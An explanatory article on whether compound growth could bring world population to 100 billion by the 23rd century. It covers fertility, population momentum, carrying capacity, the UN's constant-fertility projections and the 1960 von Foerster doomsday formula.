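# Could compound growth bring the world to 100 billion people by the 23rd century?

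## Growth rates, fertility and carrying capacity explained

World population grows when births outnumber deaths. In 2026 about 8.3 billion people are alive, and their number is rising by a little less than 1% a year. This growth compounds, because each year's percentage applies to a larger total than the last. If a rate of 0.9% held every year until 2300, the last year of the 23rd century, the world would have about 97 billion people. Demographers use such calculations to show what would follow from an assumption, and often to show that the assumption cannot last. Whether the population could approach 100 billion depends on how many children people have and how many people the Earth can supply with food, water and energy.

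### World population up to 2026

For most of history the world's population barely grew. Its growth rate, the yearly change in population as a share of its size, averaged 0.04% between 10,000 BCE and 1700, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). The doubling time, the number of years a population takes to double at a constant growth rate, is about 70 divided by the rate in per cent. At 0.04%, that is about 1,750 years. The world reached its first billion people around 1800 and its second about 120 years later. It then grew from 2.5 to 5 billion in only 37 years, from 1950 to 1987.

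The growth rate peaked in 1963 at 2.3%, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), and it has since fallen by more than half. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations figures, puts the population at 8.30 billion in July 2026 and growth at 0.83% for the year. World Bank data in FRED's *Population, Total for World* show a 0.9% rise between 2024 and 2025, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the July 2026 total at 8.2 billion. The difference of 100 million people matters little here, but the difference in growth rates is important because 0.83% held until 2300 would produce about 80 billion people, while 0.9% would produce 97 billion.

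### Fertility and replacement

Demographers measure childbearing mainly by the total fertility rate. This is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate recorded for women of that age in a given year. Few women will match the figure exactly, because birth rates change as they grow older. The measure is useful because it does not depend on how many women there are at each age. The global rate was above 5 in the 1960s (Our World in Data, *Peak global population and other key findings*, 2024). It fell to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*.

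Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which each generation just replaces itself. It is above 2 because around 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so it takes 2.05 births on average to produce one daughter, and because some girls die before they can become mothers. Where few people die young, replacement level is close to 2.1, according to the United Nations' *The impact of population momentum on future population growth* (2017). It is slightly higher for the world as a whole.

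Replacement fertility is much higher where many children die young. Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* reports that in Sweden before 1800, more than 20% of babies died before their first birthday, and 20% of the survivors died before their tenth. At most 64 girls in 100 therefore reached the age of ten, so a woman needed at least 3.2 births on average to have one daughter who did.

The net reproduction rate takes these deaths into account. It is the number of daughters per woman who survive to the age at which their mothers had them, at current birth and death rates. A population grows in the long run if this rate is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The speed of growth also depends on the length of a generation, because the long-run growth rate is roughly the natural logarithm of the net reproduction rate, divided by the average age at which women give birth.

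For the world, a total fertility rate of 2.3 means about 1.12 daughters per woman. Even if all of them survived, and mothers were 28 on average, the formula implies that growth would settle at around 0.4% a year, about half of today's 0.9%. To sustain 0.9%, women would need to have 2.7 or 2.8 children each. This calculation treats the world as one population, but countries with high fertility make up a growing share of the world's population over time and pull the average up. Most of the gap between 0.4% and today's growth comes from the world's age structure.

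### Population momentum

Population momentum is growth that continues after fertility reaches replacement level, because so many people are still young. Suppose that everyone in a small population lives to 90 and has children at 30. Large families in the past have left 300 people under 30, 200 between 30 and 59, and 100 aged 60 or over. From now on, every couple has two children.

| Years from now | Under 30 | 30 to 59 | 60 to 89 | Total |
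|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| 30 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 800 |
| 60 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| 90 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |

The population grows by half over 60 years even though no new generation is larger than the one before it. In the first 30 years there are 300 births and only 100 deaths, because the oldest generation is small. In the next 30 there are 300 births and 200 deaths. Growth stops once the older generations are as large as the younger ones.

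The demographer Nathan Keyfitz named the effect in 1971. In *Population Momentum Across the Demographic Transition* (2011), Blue and Espenshade define momentum as the size at which a population would stop changing, divided by its size today, if fertility moved to replacement level at once, death rates stayed constant and there was no migration. In the invented population it is 900/600, or 1.5. Blue and Espenshade found that momentum generally peaked between 1.4 and 1.6 in the 11 developing countries they studied, but reached only about 1.2 in the European countries during the historical fall in birth and death rates. According to the United Nations projections in *Momentum of Population Growth*, Nigeria's population would have risen from 114 million in 2000 to 183 million in 2050 even if every family had switched to two children in 2000.

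The United Nations ran the same exercise for the whole world and found that with replacement fertility everywhere from 2015, the population would still have grown from 7.4 billion to 8.9 billion by 2050 before levelling off at about 9 billion. In its 2024 projections, the UN attributes 79% of the growth expected by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to today's age structure.

Momentum can add a fifth or a half to a population, but only once, and a world of 100 billion would need a twelvefold increase. Momentum can also shrink a population. In Japan, fertility has been low for decades and the generations of childbearing age are small, so the population would keep shrinking for several decades even if fertility returned immediately to 2.1 children per woman.

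### The demographic transition

The world's age structure is young because of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths fall first, and the population grows quickly until births follow. Our World in Data divides the process into five stages:

1. Birth and death rates are both high, and the population hardly grows.
2. Health improves and deaths fall, but births stay high. Growth speeds up.
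3. Births begin to fall as well, and growth slows. Parents expect more of their children to survive, children contribute less to the family's income, and women gain more say over their lives.
4. Births and deaths are both low, and rapid growth ends.
5. The population grows or shrinks according to where fertility settles.

Sweden has kept national records since 1749, long enough to cover the whole course. The rates below up to the 1930s come from *Historisk statistik för Sverige* (1969), published by its statistical office, Statistiska centralbyrån. The 2025 rates are based on the 97,500 births and 10.6 million inhabitants in Statistics Sweden's *Sweden's population 2025* (2026) and the 92,200 deaths in the data series *Sweden*.

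| Period | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Growth from births and deaths, % a year | Average population, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1751–1760 | 35.7 | 27.2 | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| 1801–1810 | 30.9 | 28.2 | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| 1821–1830 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 1.10 | 2.8 |
| 1871–1880 | 30.5 | 18.3 | 1.22 | 4.4 |
| 1901–1910 | 25.8 | 14.9 | 1.09 | 5.3 |
| 1931–1940 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 0.28 | 6.3 |
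| 2025 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 0.05 | 10.6 |

Before 1800, Sweden's population grew in bursts, and crises reversed part of the growth. In 1773, after famine, deaths reached 52 per 1,000 people and births fell to 26, so the population shrank by almost 3% in a year. The death rate began its lasting decline around 1800, but the birth rate stayed at its old level until the 1860s. The wide gap between the two produced Sweden's fastest growth, even while many Swedes emigrated. By the 1930s the gap had nearly closed. The birth rate then recovered to 18.5 per 1,000 in the 1940s before falling again.

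A population's growth rate is the gap between its birth rate and its death rate, so very different societies can have the same growth rate. Sweden in the 1750s (the first row of the table) was growing at almost exactly the pace of the world in 2026, but its birth rate was about twice the world's present rate and its death rate was more than three times as high.

Developing countries went through the change much faster. Life expectancy in India rose from about 38 years in the early 1950s to nearly 47 15 years later, partly because of medical techniques from abroad. Births did not fall at the same time. Blue and Espenshade put average growth in developing countries after the Second World War at more than 2% a year, with some countries above 3 or even 4%, whereas Sweden had reached only 1.2% in its fastest decade. World population growth peaked during this period, in 1963.

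The pattern is a less certain guide to the future. Blue and Espenshade treat it as a general description that individual countries need not follow. In France, births and deaths fell more or less together, so there was no surge in population momentum of the usual kind. Fertility has fallen below replacement level in almost every country that has reached low mortality and low fertility, but few have been there for long, and some demographers have found signs that fertility recovers at very high levels of development. The transition explains the slowdown since 1963 well, but it cannot establish whether women in 2200 will have an average of 1.5 children or 2.5, a difference that would determine whether the population shrinks or multiplies over two centuries.

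### Maximum and sustainable carrying capacity

If fertility stayed high enough for growth to continue, physical limits would eventually stop it. Ecologists call the population that an environment can support its carrying capacity. PRB's *Glossary of Demographic Terms* defines it as "the maximum sustainable size of a resident population in a given ecosystem", which combines two quantities that can differ greatly. Maximum carrying capacity is the largest population that a given technology and diet could keep alive. Sustainable carrying capacity is the population that an environment could support indefinitely, at a specified standard of living, without depleting natural stocks such as soil and groundwater.

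In *How Many People Can Earth Hold?*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen (1992) uses a farmer's field to illustrate the gap between current and sustainable population. The field has 60 inches of topsoil over bedrock, the crop's roots need 18 inches, and farming wastes one inch of soil a year. Harvests stay as good as ever for 42 years, then begin to drop in the 43rd, when the roots reach rock. Until then, anyone judging by the harvests alone would have thought the farm sound. Similarly, the fact that 8.3 billion people are alive proves that Earth can support at least that many under present conditions, but not how many could live here indefinitely.

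Neither capacity is a single number. If food is the limit, Cohen's basic formula is:

supportable population = farmable land × yield per unit of land ÷ consumption per person

Every term on the right depends partly on what people do. Diet alone can change the answer by a factor of two. Cohen cites an estimate by the World Hunger Program at Brown University that the harvests of the time, shared equally, could feed 5.5 billion vegetarians, 3.7 billion people who got 15% of their calories from animal products, or 2.8 billion who got 25%. Technology matters even more. A 1983 study of 117 countries, excluding China, estimated that in 2000 they could support 5.7 billion people with simple farming methods and 32.3 billion with advanced ones. The economist T. N. Srinivasan objected that such studies contain almost no economics, and that farmers will not invest in the land, machinery and skills needed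 to reach the higher figure unless it pays them to. Trade also complicates local estimates. Hong Kong, for example, feeds more than 14,000 people per square mile without relying on its own soil.

The time span raises the hardest problem. Using up a resource need not harm later generations if they find a substitute at least as good, but nobody can say in advance which resources will be replaceable or whether substitutes will come in time. Much of the disagreement over sustainable capacity comes from this uncertainty, which better measurements of soil or water cannot resolve on their own.

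### The scarcest necessity sets the limit

A population needs many things at once, and whichever is scarcest relative to need limits its size. The idea comes from farming, where it is called Liebig's law of the minimum. Adding an input raises a crop's yield only if that input is the scarcest one. If a field lacks nitrogen, adding nitrogen raises the yield until phosphorus runs short, and adding phosphorus then raises it until water runs short.

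For a human population, the rule means working out a separate capacity for each necessity and taking the lowest. Suppose a planet has enough farmland for 30 billion people, enough phosphorus for 20 billion and enough fresh water for 12 billion. Its capacity is 12 billion, and doubling the yield of its farmland without saving any water would not change that. If engineers doubled the water supply, the capacity would rise only to 20 billion, because phosphorus would become the binding limit, the one a growing population reaches first. Showing that the Earth could hold 100 billion people therefore requires showing that every necessity would suffice for that number, since a single shortage with no remedy would rule it out.

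The capacities affect one another, so relieving one shortage can bring another closer. Heavy fertiliser use raises harvests but pollutes rivers. Desalination plants can turn seawater into fresh water, but they need energy, and nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat.

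## How a constant growth rate leads to 100 billion people

How soon a growing population would run into such limits depends on its growth rate. If the rate r stays constant, a population that starts at N₀ reaches this size after t years:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)

Here e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. To find the rate that a target requires, divide both sides by N₀, take natural logarithms and divide by t:

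r = ln(N(t) ÷ N₀) ÷ t

One hundred billion is about 12.05 times the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, and the natural logarithm of 12.05 is 2.489. The required growth rate is therefore 2.489 divided by the number of years available. To reach 100 billion in 2201, the first year of the 23rd century, the population would have to grow by 1.42% a year for 175 years. Reaching it in 2226, after 200 years, would require 1.24% a year, and reaching it in 2300 would require 0.91%.

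None of these rates is high by recent standards. According to the United Nations' *World Population to 2300* (2004), the world's population grew an average of 1.76% a year between 1950 and 2000, and 1.22% a year in the early 2000s. If growth returned to 1.22% and stayed there, the population would pass 100 billion around 2230.

The formula treats growth as continuous, whereas published rates usually compare one year's total with the previous year's. A published rate g corresponds to a continuous rate r = ln(1 + g). The lecture notes *Mathematical Theory for Social Scientists* call the difference negligible at a few per cent per period. That is true for a single year, but over 200 years, growth of 2.1% turns 8.3 billion into 530 billion if it compounds yearly and 553 billion if it compounds continuously. The table uses yearly compounding.

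| Growth per year | Doubling time, years | Population after 200 years, billions | Year in which it passes 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 22.5 | 2525 |
| 0.9% | 77 | 50 | 2304 |
| 1.0% | 70 | 61 | 2276 |
| 1.2% | 58 | 90 | 2235 |
| 2.1% | 33 | 530 | 2146 |

Small differences in the growth rate have large effects over 200 years. Each extra 0.1 percentage point multiplies the final population by about 1.22, because e^(0.001 × 200) ≈ 1.22. An extra half point multiplies it by about 2.7.

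The assumption of a constant growth rate has little historical support. *World Population in 2050* (Cohen, 2002) estimates that the population took 16 or 17 centuries to double from about a quarter of a billion people 2,000 years ago, but that its most recent doubling took only about 39 years. Reaching 100 billion by 2226 would take 3.6 doublings of about 56 years each.

### How many children each growth rate requires

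The link between the net reproduction rate and long-run growth makes it possible to translate growth rates into family sizes. If mothers are 29 on average when they give birth:

r ≈ ln(net reproduction rate) ÷ 29

Multiplying the net reproduction rate by the replacement level of about 2.1 gives the number of children per woman.

| Year of reaching 100 billion | Growth per year | Surviving daughters per woman | Children per woman |
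|---|---|---|---|
| 2201 | 1.42% | 1.51 | 3.2 |
| 2226 | 1.24% | 1.43 | 3.0 |
| 2300 | 0.91% | 1.30 | 2.7 |

The shortcut agrees well with more detailed calculations. In one of its 2004 scenarios, the United Nations assumed that women everywhere would eventually have an average of 2.35 children and that few people would die young. Its population grows at a rate averaging 0.49% a year between 2050 and 2300. With a replacement level of 2.05, which suits such low death rates, the shortcut gives 0.47%.

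The United Nations put fertility at 2.25 children per woman in 2024. With a replacement level of 2.1, that would produce long-run growth of only about 0.24% a year. The 0.4% calculated earlier is higher because it was based on fertility rounded up to 2.3 and on every girl surviving. Growth of 0.24% would bring the world to about 16 billion people by 2300, and population momentum might add a fifth to that.

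The rest of today's growth comes from population momentum, so the growth rate will fall unless fertility rises. Reaching 100 billion by 2226 would take about three children per woman, close to the world average of 2.96 that the United Nations' *World Population Projections to 2150* (1998) estimated for the early 1990s.

### The United Nations' constant-fertility projections

The figure of 16 billion comes from treating the world as a single population. The UN has several times made more detailed projections that keep fertility in each country or region at its present level for ever. These constant-fertility projections give far larger totals.

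| Year of publication | What stays constant | World population in 2150 | World population in 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Fertility of 1990 | 694 billion | – |
| 1998 | Fertility of 1990–1995 | 296 billion | – |
| 2004 | Fertility of 1995–2000 | 244 billion | 134 trillion |
| 2011 | Fertility of 2005–2010 | – | 34 trillion |
| 2011 | Fertility and death rates of 2005–2010 | – | 3.5 trillion |

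The first figure comes from the United Nations' *Long-range world population projections* (1992). In his article that year, Cohen calculated that 694 billion people would mean 12,100 per square mile of land, not far below Hong Kong's density. A population of 100 billion would mean about 1,740 people per square mile, or 670 per square kilometre, averaged over all land, including deserts and ice sheets. For comparison, the UN's main projection in 2004 was that India would have 491 people per square kilometre in 2100. At 134 trillion, there would be nearly one person per square metre of land.

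Population projections depend heavily on the starting level of fertility. Between its 1992 and 1998 projections, the UN lowered its figure for world fertility in 1990–1995 by about a tenth, from 3.31 to 2.96 children per woman. That was the main reason the projected population for 2150 fell by more than half.

UN News' *World population in 2300 could stabilize at 9 billion, UN estimates* misstates the 2004 result for 2300 as 1.34 trillion people. The UN's own report gives 134 trillion, and the article's earlier figures, 44 billion for 2100 and 244 billion for 2150, support the report. They imply growth of 3.4% a year between 2100 and 2150. To reach only 1.34 trillion by 2300, growth would have to slow abruptly to 1.1% a year, even though the projection assumes constant fertility everywhere.

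The UN did not expect any of these totals. It described 134 trillion as "unrealistic, and almost unimaginable" and said that its long-range projections in general "are not forecasts." It compared making them to predicting the result of a basketball game after five minutes. Nobody can do that reliably, but a coach may still call a timeout if the early play is going badly. The 1998 report adds that no serious estimate of the Earth's carrying capacity has come near 296 billion.

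The earliest of these projections held fertility constant at its 1990 level, which would have given the world 11 billion people by 2025. The actual number was about 8.2 billion, because fertility fell by almost a third.

### Why these totals exceed simple compounding

In 1995 the world had 5.7 billion people and was growing by about 1.4% a year. Compounding at that rate until 2150 gives 49 billion, a sixth of the 296 billion in the UN's 1998 projection. Most of the gap arises because high-fertility populations make up a growing share of the world total.

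In a hypothetical world of 8 billion people, 7 billion belong to a group that shrinks by 0.5% a year, and 1 billion belong to a group that grows by 2.5% a year. Neither rate ever changes, and everyone's descendants stay in the same group. The table uses the continuous formula.

| Years from now | Shrinking group, billions | Growing group, billions | Total, billions | Growth of the total, % a year |
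|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | −0.1 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 16.4 | 1.7 |
| 150 | 3.3 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 148.4 | 151.0 | 2.4 |

At first, the large group loses 35 million people a year and the small one gains 25 million, so the world's population shrinks. This decline lasts about 11 years. A demographer who looked only at the total and compounded its initial rate of decline would predict 6.2 billion people after 200 years. The two groups would actually total 151 billion people, 98% of them in the growing group.

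The total population's growth rate rises throughout, but it can never exceed 2.5%, the rate of the faster-growing group. In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the rate keeps rising as the population grows.

The UN's regional figures show the same pattern. In the 1998 constant-fertility projection, Africa's population rises from 0.72 billion in 1995 to 213 billion in 2150, while Europe's falls from 728 million to 281 million and China's from 1.22 billion to 1.15 billion. Africa's share of world population grows from 13% to 72%. World population growth increases from about 1.6% a year between 2000 and 2025 to 3.4% between 2125 and 2150, even though fertility stays constant in every region.

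The United Nations' *World demographic trends* (2011) includes a projection that keeps both fertility and death rates constant in every country. Average world fertility still rises from 2.6 children per woman to 6.2 by 2300, because a growing majority of the world's women live in countries with large families. Those countries also have high death rates, so average world life expectancy falls from 68 years to 53. The projected population in 2300 is 3.5 trillion, with 3.15 trillion people in Africa and 100 million in Europe.

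The result also depends on how finely a projection divides the world. Two groups of equal size that grow by 1% and 3% a year will together multiply about 205-fold in 200 years. If both grew by the average of 2%, they would multiply only 55-fold. A projection that applies one average rate to a whole region therefore misses the growth of the region's fastest-growing countries. The UN used eight large regions in 1998 and 228 countries and areas in 2004. The finer division may help explain why the projected total for 2150 fell only from 296 to 244 billion, even though births had continued to decline.

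Falling death rates also increase the totals, because most constant-fertility projections assume that people will live longer while family size stays the same. In the 2011 exercise, this assumption raises the total from 3.5 trillion to 34 trillion. The 1998 report separates the effects of fertility and life expectancy for India. The country would have 7.4 billion people in 2150 if both stayed at their 1990s levels, 18.5 billion if only life expectancy rose, and 1.7 billion if life expectancy rose and fertility fell to replacement level. Rising life expectancy thus multiplies the total by 2.5, while falling fertility divides it by about 11.

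These calculations assume that a place or group's high fertility stays fixed. In the invented world, even modest movement out of the growing group would change the outcome. If enough of its members' children adopted the majority's smaller families to lower the group's growth from 2.5% to 1.5%, it would have 20 billion people after 200 years instead of 148 billion. Whether any real high-fertility group can keep its birth rate for two centuries depends on how people behave, which these calculations don't predict.

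### Why long-run growth must average zero

Mathematicians were working on such problems long before reliable population figures existed. According to Bacaër (2011), in *Euler and the geometric growth of populations (1748–1761)*, the chapter on exponentials and logarithms in Leonhard Euler's *Introductio in Analysin Infinitorum* (1748) included four examples about population growth. In one, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) reproduces, six people survive the biblical flood and the population reaches a million 200 years later. The reader has to find the yearly growth rate, which is about 6.2%. In 1760 Euler added an age structure to his account of exponential growth, anticipating the 20th-century theory of "stable" populations, which is the basis for linking fertility to long-run growth.

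The English clergyman Thomas Malthus made compound growth part of the debate about resources. In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while food production could grow only by constant amounts. Opusculum (2009), a newsletter on Euler scholarship, notes that Malthus credited one of his calculations to Euler, and that Charles Darwin may have taken that calculation from Malthus.

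If the billion people alive around 1800 had doubled every 25 years, there would now be more than 500 billion. Malthus believed that hunger and other hardships would prevent such growth by holding the population down to what the food supply allowed. In fact, the population grew about eightfold, and in many regions food production grew faster.

Cohen recounts that in 1970 the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale applied the same reasoning to the United States, whose population had grown by half since 1940, or about 1.35% a year. Coale calculated that if this continued, the country would have a billion people shortly before 2100 and, six or seven centuries later, one person for every square foot of its land. After about 1,500 years, its people would outweigh the Earth. In a few thousand years, they would form a ball of flesh whose surface expanded at the speed of light. Coale concluded that humanity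 must have "a rate of growth very close to zero in the long run".

A population's average growth rate over t years is ln(final population ÷ starting population) ÷ t. If the final population has any upper limit, the logarithm has one too, so the highest possible average rate falls towards zero as t increases. For example, if the Earth could support a trillion people, growth from 8.3 billion to a trillion would average 0.48% a year over 1,000 years, or 0.05% over 10,000 years, which is about as slow as growth was before 1700. The average also cannot stay below zero for ever, because the population would die out.

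Space travel would not remove the limit. Even if people spread outwards at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would increase only with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes.

Coale's argument proves that no constant growth rate above zero can last indefinitely. This is compatible with 200 years of growth at 1.24% and a halt at 100 billion, and equally with a peak at 10 billion followed by a long decline. Population could also rise and fall greatly while its growth averages zero. The argument does not establish how growth will end. Cohen points out that calculations of carrying capacity cannot show whether births will fall or deaths will rise, and for the people concerned, no difference matters more.

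### How much time extra capacity buys

By the same formula, if new technology multiplies carrying capacity by some factor, a population growing at a constant rate r uses up the gain in ln(factor) ÷ r years. Since ln(10) is about 2.30, a tenfold increase lasts about 230 years at 1% growth, 110 years at 2.1%, and 460 years at 0.5%.

At 1% growth, today's population would reach 10 billion in about 19 years, 100 billion in about 250 and a trillion in about 480. Each tenfold increase in the number of people the world can support therefore adds only about 230 years of growth, although it requires ten times as much food, water and energy. Halving the growth rate would double each of these periods without any increase in capacity.

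Estimates of how many people the Earth can support often differ by a factor of ten or more. This difference is decisive for the period to 2300, because a population growing 1% a year would reach a limit of 10 billion in the 2040s but a limit of 100 billion only in the 2270s. It would hardly matter over several thousand years of constant growth.

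## The 1960 forecast that growth would keep accelerating

In 1960, constant growth was a cautious assumption, because the world's growth rate had been rising for centuries. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, extended that acceleration into the future in *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science*. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their formula gives a population of 100 billion in early 2025.

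### Why more people might mean faster growth

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ because they communicate and can form coalitions. In game theory terms, competing animals play against one another, and one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People who communicate well play as a single team against nature, and extra members can make the team stronger. The growth rate might then rise with the population.

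The paper supports this idea with little more than the growth of cities and mass communication. The economist Michael Kremer later gave a fuller account, which Korotayev and Malkov (2012) set out in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*. Each person has a small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. A population ten times as large therefore improves its technology at ten times the rate. If population always grows to the size that technology can support, its growth rate rises tenfold too. A population ten times as large, growing at ten times the rate, adds a hundred times as many people each year.

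Both accounts treat humanity as one connected population, although for most of history the people of Tasmania, Hawaii and the Kalahari had no contact with each other. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most of the world's people lived in a belt of societies across North Africa and Eurasia, where crops, wheels and ironworking spread from region to region. Tasmania had only about 4,000 people, too few to affect the world total. This reply makes a link between population and invention plausible, but it does not show that the growth rate rose in exact proportion to population.

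### Deriving the formula

Von Foerster and his colleagues let the growth rate rise with a power of the population N:

growth rate = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population:

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives:

k × N^(−1/k) = a₀ × (t₀ − t)

The right side falls to zero at the date t₀, and the left side can do so only if N is infinite. Solving for N gives the formula in the paper:

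N = K ÷ (t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k ÷ a₀)^k

If k is 1, the growth rate is directly proportional to population, and the curve is a hyperbola. Suppose a population of 1 billion is growing by 1% a year, and its growth rate doubles whenever its size does. It reaches 2 billion after 50 years, 4 billion after another 25 and 8 billion after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. At a constant 1%, the population would reach only 2.7 billion in that time.

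### Fitting 2,000 years of estimates

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They then used least squares, a method that picks the curve with the smallest total of squared errors, and obtained:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical error was about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate in any year is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left until t₀, and the next doubling takes about half the time left. In 1960 the doubling time was 34 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that it would have been about five years by 2016 and about six months by the end of 2025.

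The authors emphasised that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. This figure is misleading because it compares the 69 years from 1958 to 2027 with all the years since Christ. During those 69 years, the formula takes the population from 2.7 billion to infinity. The authors also calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his time, could have predicted the date when the formula reaches infinity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

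The curve also fits the distant past less well than the 7% suggests. It gives about 95 million people in the year 1, but Cohen later estimated about 250 million. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, assembled 206 population figures covering 12,000 years. They found that the total stayed near 200 million for more than 500 years around the time of the Roman Empire, a pause that a steadily accelerating curve cannot reproduce.

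A high goodness-of-fit score can hide errors of this size. Korotayev and Malkov fitted a hyperbola to population estimates for the years 1 to 1973, and it accounts for 99.9% of the variation. Its figure for the year 1 is too low, at 81 million people, but this barely lowers the score because most of the variation comes from recent centuries, when populations were large. The curve reaches infinity in 2014. They also fitted a steeper curve to world economic output. It accounts for 99.9% of the variation too, and they noted that it would have reached infinity on 23 July 2005.

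### The forecast against the record

For three decades the 1960 formula did well. The table compares it with rounded population estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Growth rate in the formula, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 2015 | 15 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
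| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14 |
| Early 2025 | 100 | 8.2 | 55 |

Until the early 1990s the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two checks of it in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. The formula's prediction passed the actual population around 1993. It was 13% too high in 2000 and more than three times the actual population in 2020.

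The formula went wrong on the growth rate much earlier than on the total. The real rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963, well above the formula's 1.6%, and the extra people born in those years kept the total above the forecast for a long time. But the formula required the rate to keep rising, and by 1995 it implied growth of 3.1% when the real figure was about 1.4%. Anyone who checked only the total would not have noticed the failure until 30 years after growth had stopped accelerating.

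In an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Cohen said the forecast failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. In Kremer's account, population keeps growing to whatever size technology can support. Technology kept improving and the food supply kept growing after the 1960s, but women had fewer children, so technical progress no longer made the population grow faster. Two thousand years of estimates contained no sign of this change because nothing like it had happened to the world as a whole during that time. A longer record would not have been a better guide, since the process that produced the curve changed within a few years of the paper's publication.

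### The authors' call to limit births

For more than a century, the usual fear about population had been famine (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). Von Foerster and colleagues disagreed. They reasoned that because the population had stayed close to their curve through several technological revolutions, people had always found ways to feed themselves and would do so for at least three more generations. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."

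Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population constant as a thermostat does temperature. They thought finding a way to keep population at a chosen level mattered more than which level was chosen. With an average lifespan of 70 years, a constant population needs one birth a year for every 70 people, or about 14 per 1,000. In 1960 this meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They listed proposals that others had made, including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and warned that any such control would be extraordinarily difficult to establish. World fertility has since fallen to 2.25 children per woman, about the family size they called for, without any worldwide control.

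Commentators disagree about how seriously they meant the date. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and Cohen calls the choice of day a joke. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but its margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the paper combined serious analysis with deliberate theatre, and doubted that its authors expected humanity to end that day. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that people should act on population growth before finite resources curbed it. Rocha credits Javier Birchenall's 2026 retrospective in *Science*, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, with showing the paper's innovation, successes and eventual failure, but thinks that Birchenall missed the humour.

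The 1960 paper can be read as a conditional projection or as a forecast. Its subtitle is conditional: population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia. But the authors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. Critical letters followed in 1961, and in 1962 the authors published "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". They probably never expected an infinite population, but they did expect growth to keep accelerating unless people deliberately stopped it.

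### Newer curves and the turn to slower growth

Physicists have continued to fit curves to world population, but they disagree about how far back the hyperbola reaches. *Hominid evolution* (2010) describes it as a fairly good approximation from the Palaeolithic to modern times. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds it only between about 1700 and 2000. Yakovenko plots 1 divided by the population against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight falling line. The population would become infinite where the line meets zero. The figures for 1700 to 2000 lie close to a line that meets zero in 2030. Before 1700, growth accelerated much more slowly, which agrees better with the estimates for Roman times.

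Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels and shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population until 2000. This correlation does not prove that fossil fuels caused the change, but cheap energy would explain why growth sped up when it did.

After 2000, the points on Yakovenko's graph bend away from the line. To follow them, Yakovenko replaces the infinite spike with a rounded peak:

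N = C ÷ √((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

Here C is 263 billion, t₀ is 2030 and τ, which sets the width of the peak, is 32 years. Far from 2030, τ hardly matters and the curve is almost a hyperbola. The population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. Yakovenko suggests that growth had to stop accelerating once the time it took to transform the population became as short as a human life.

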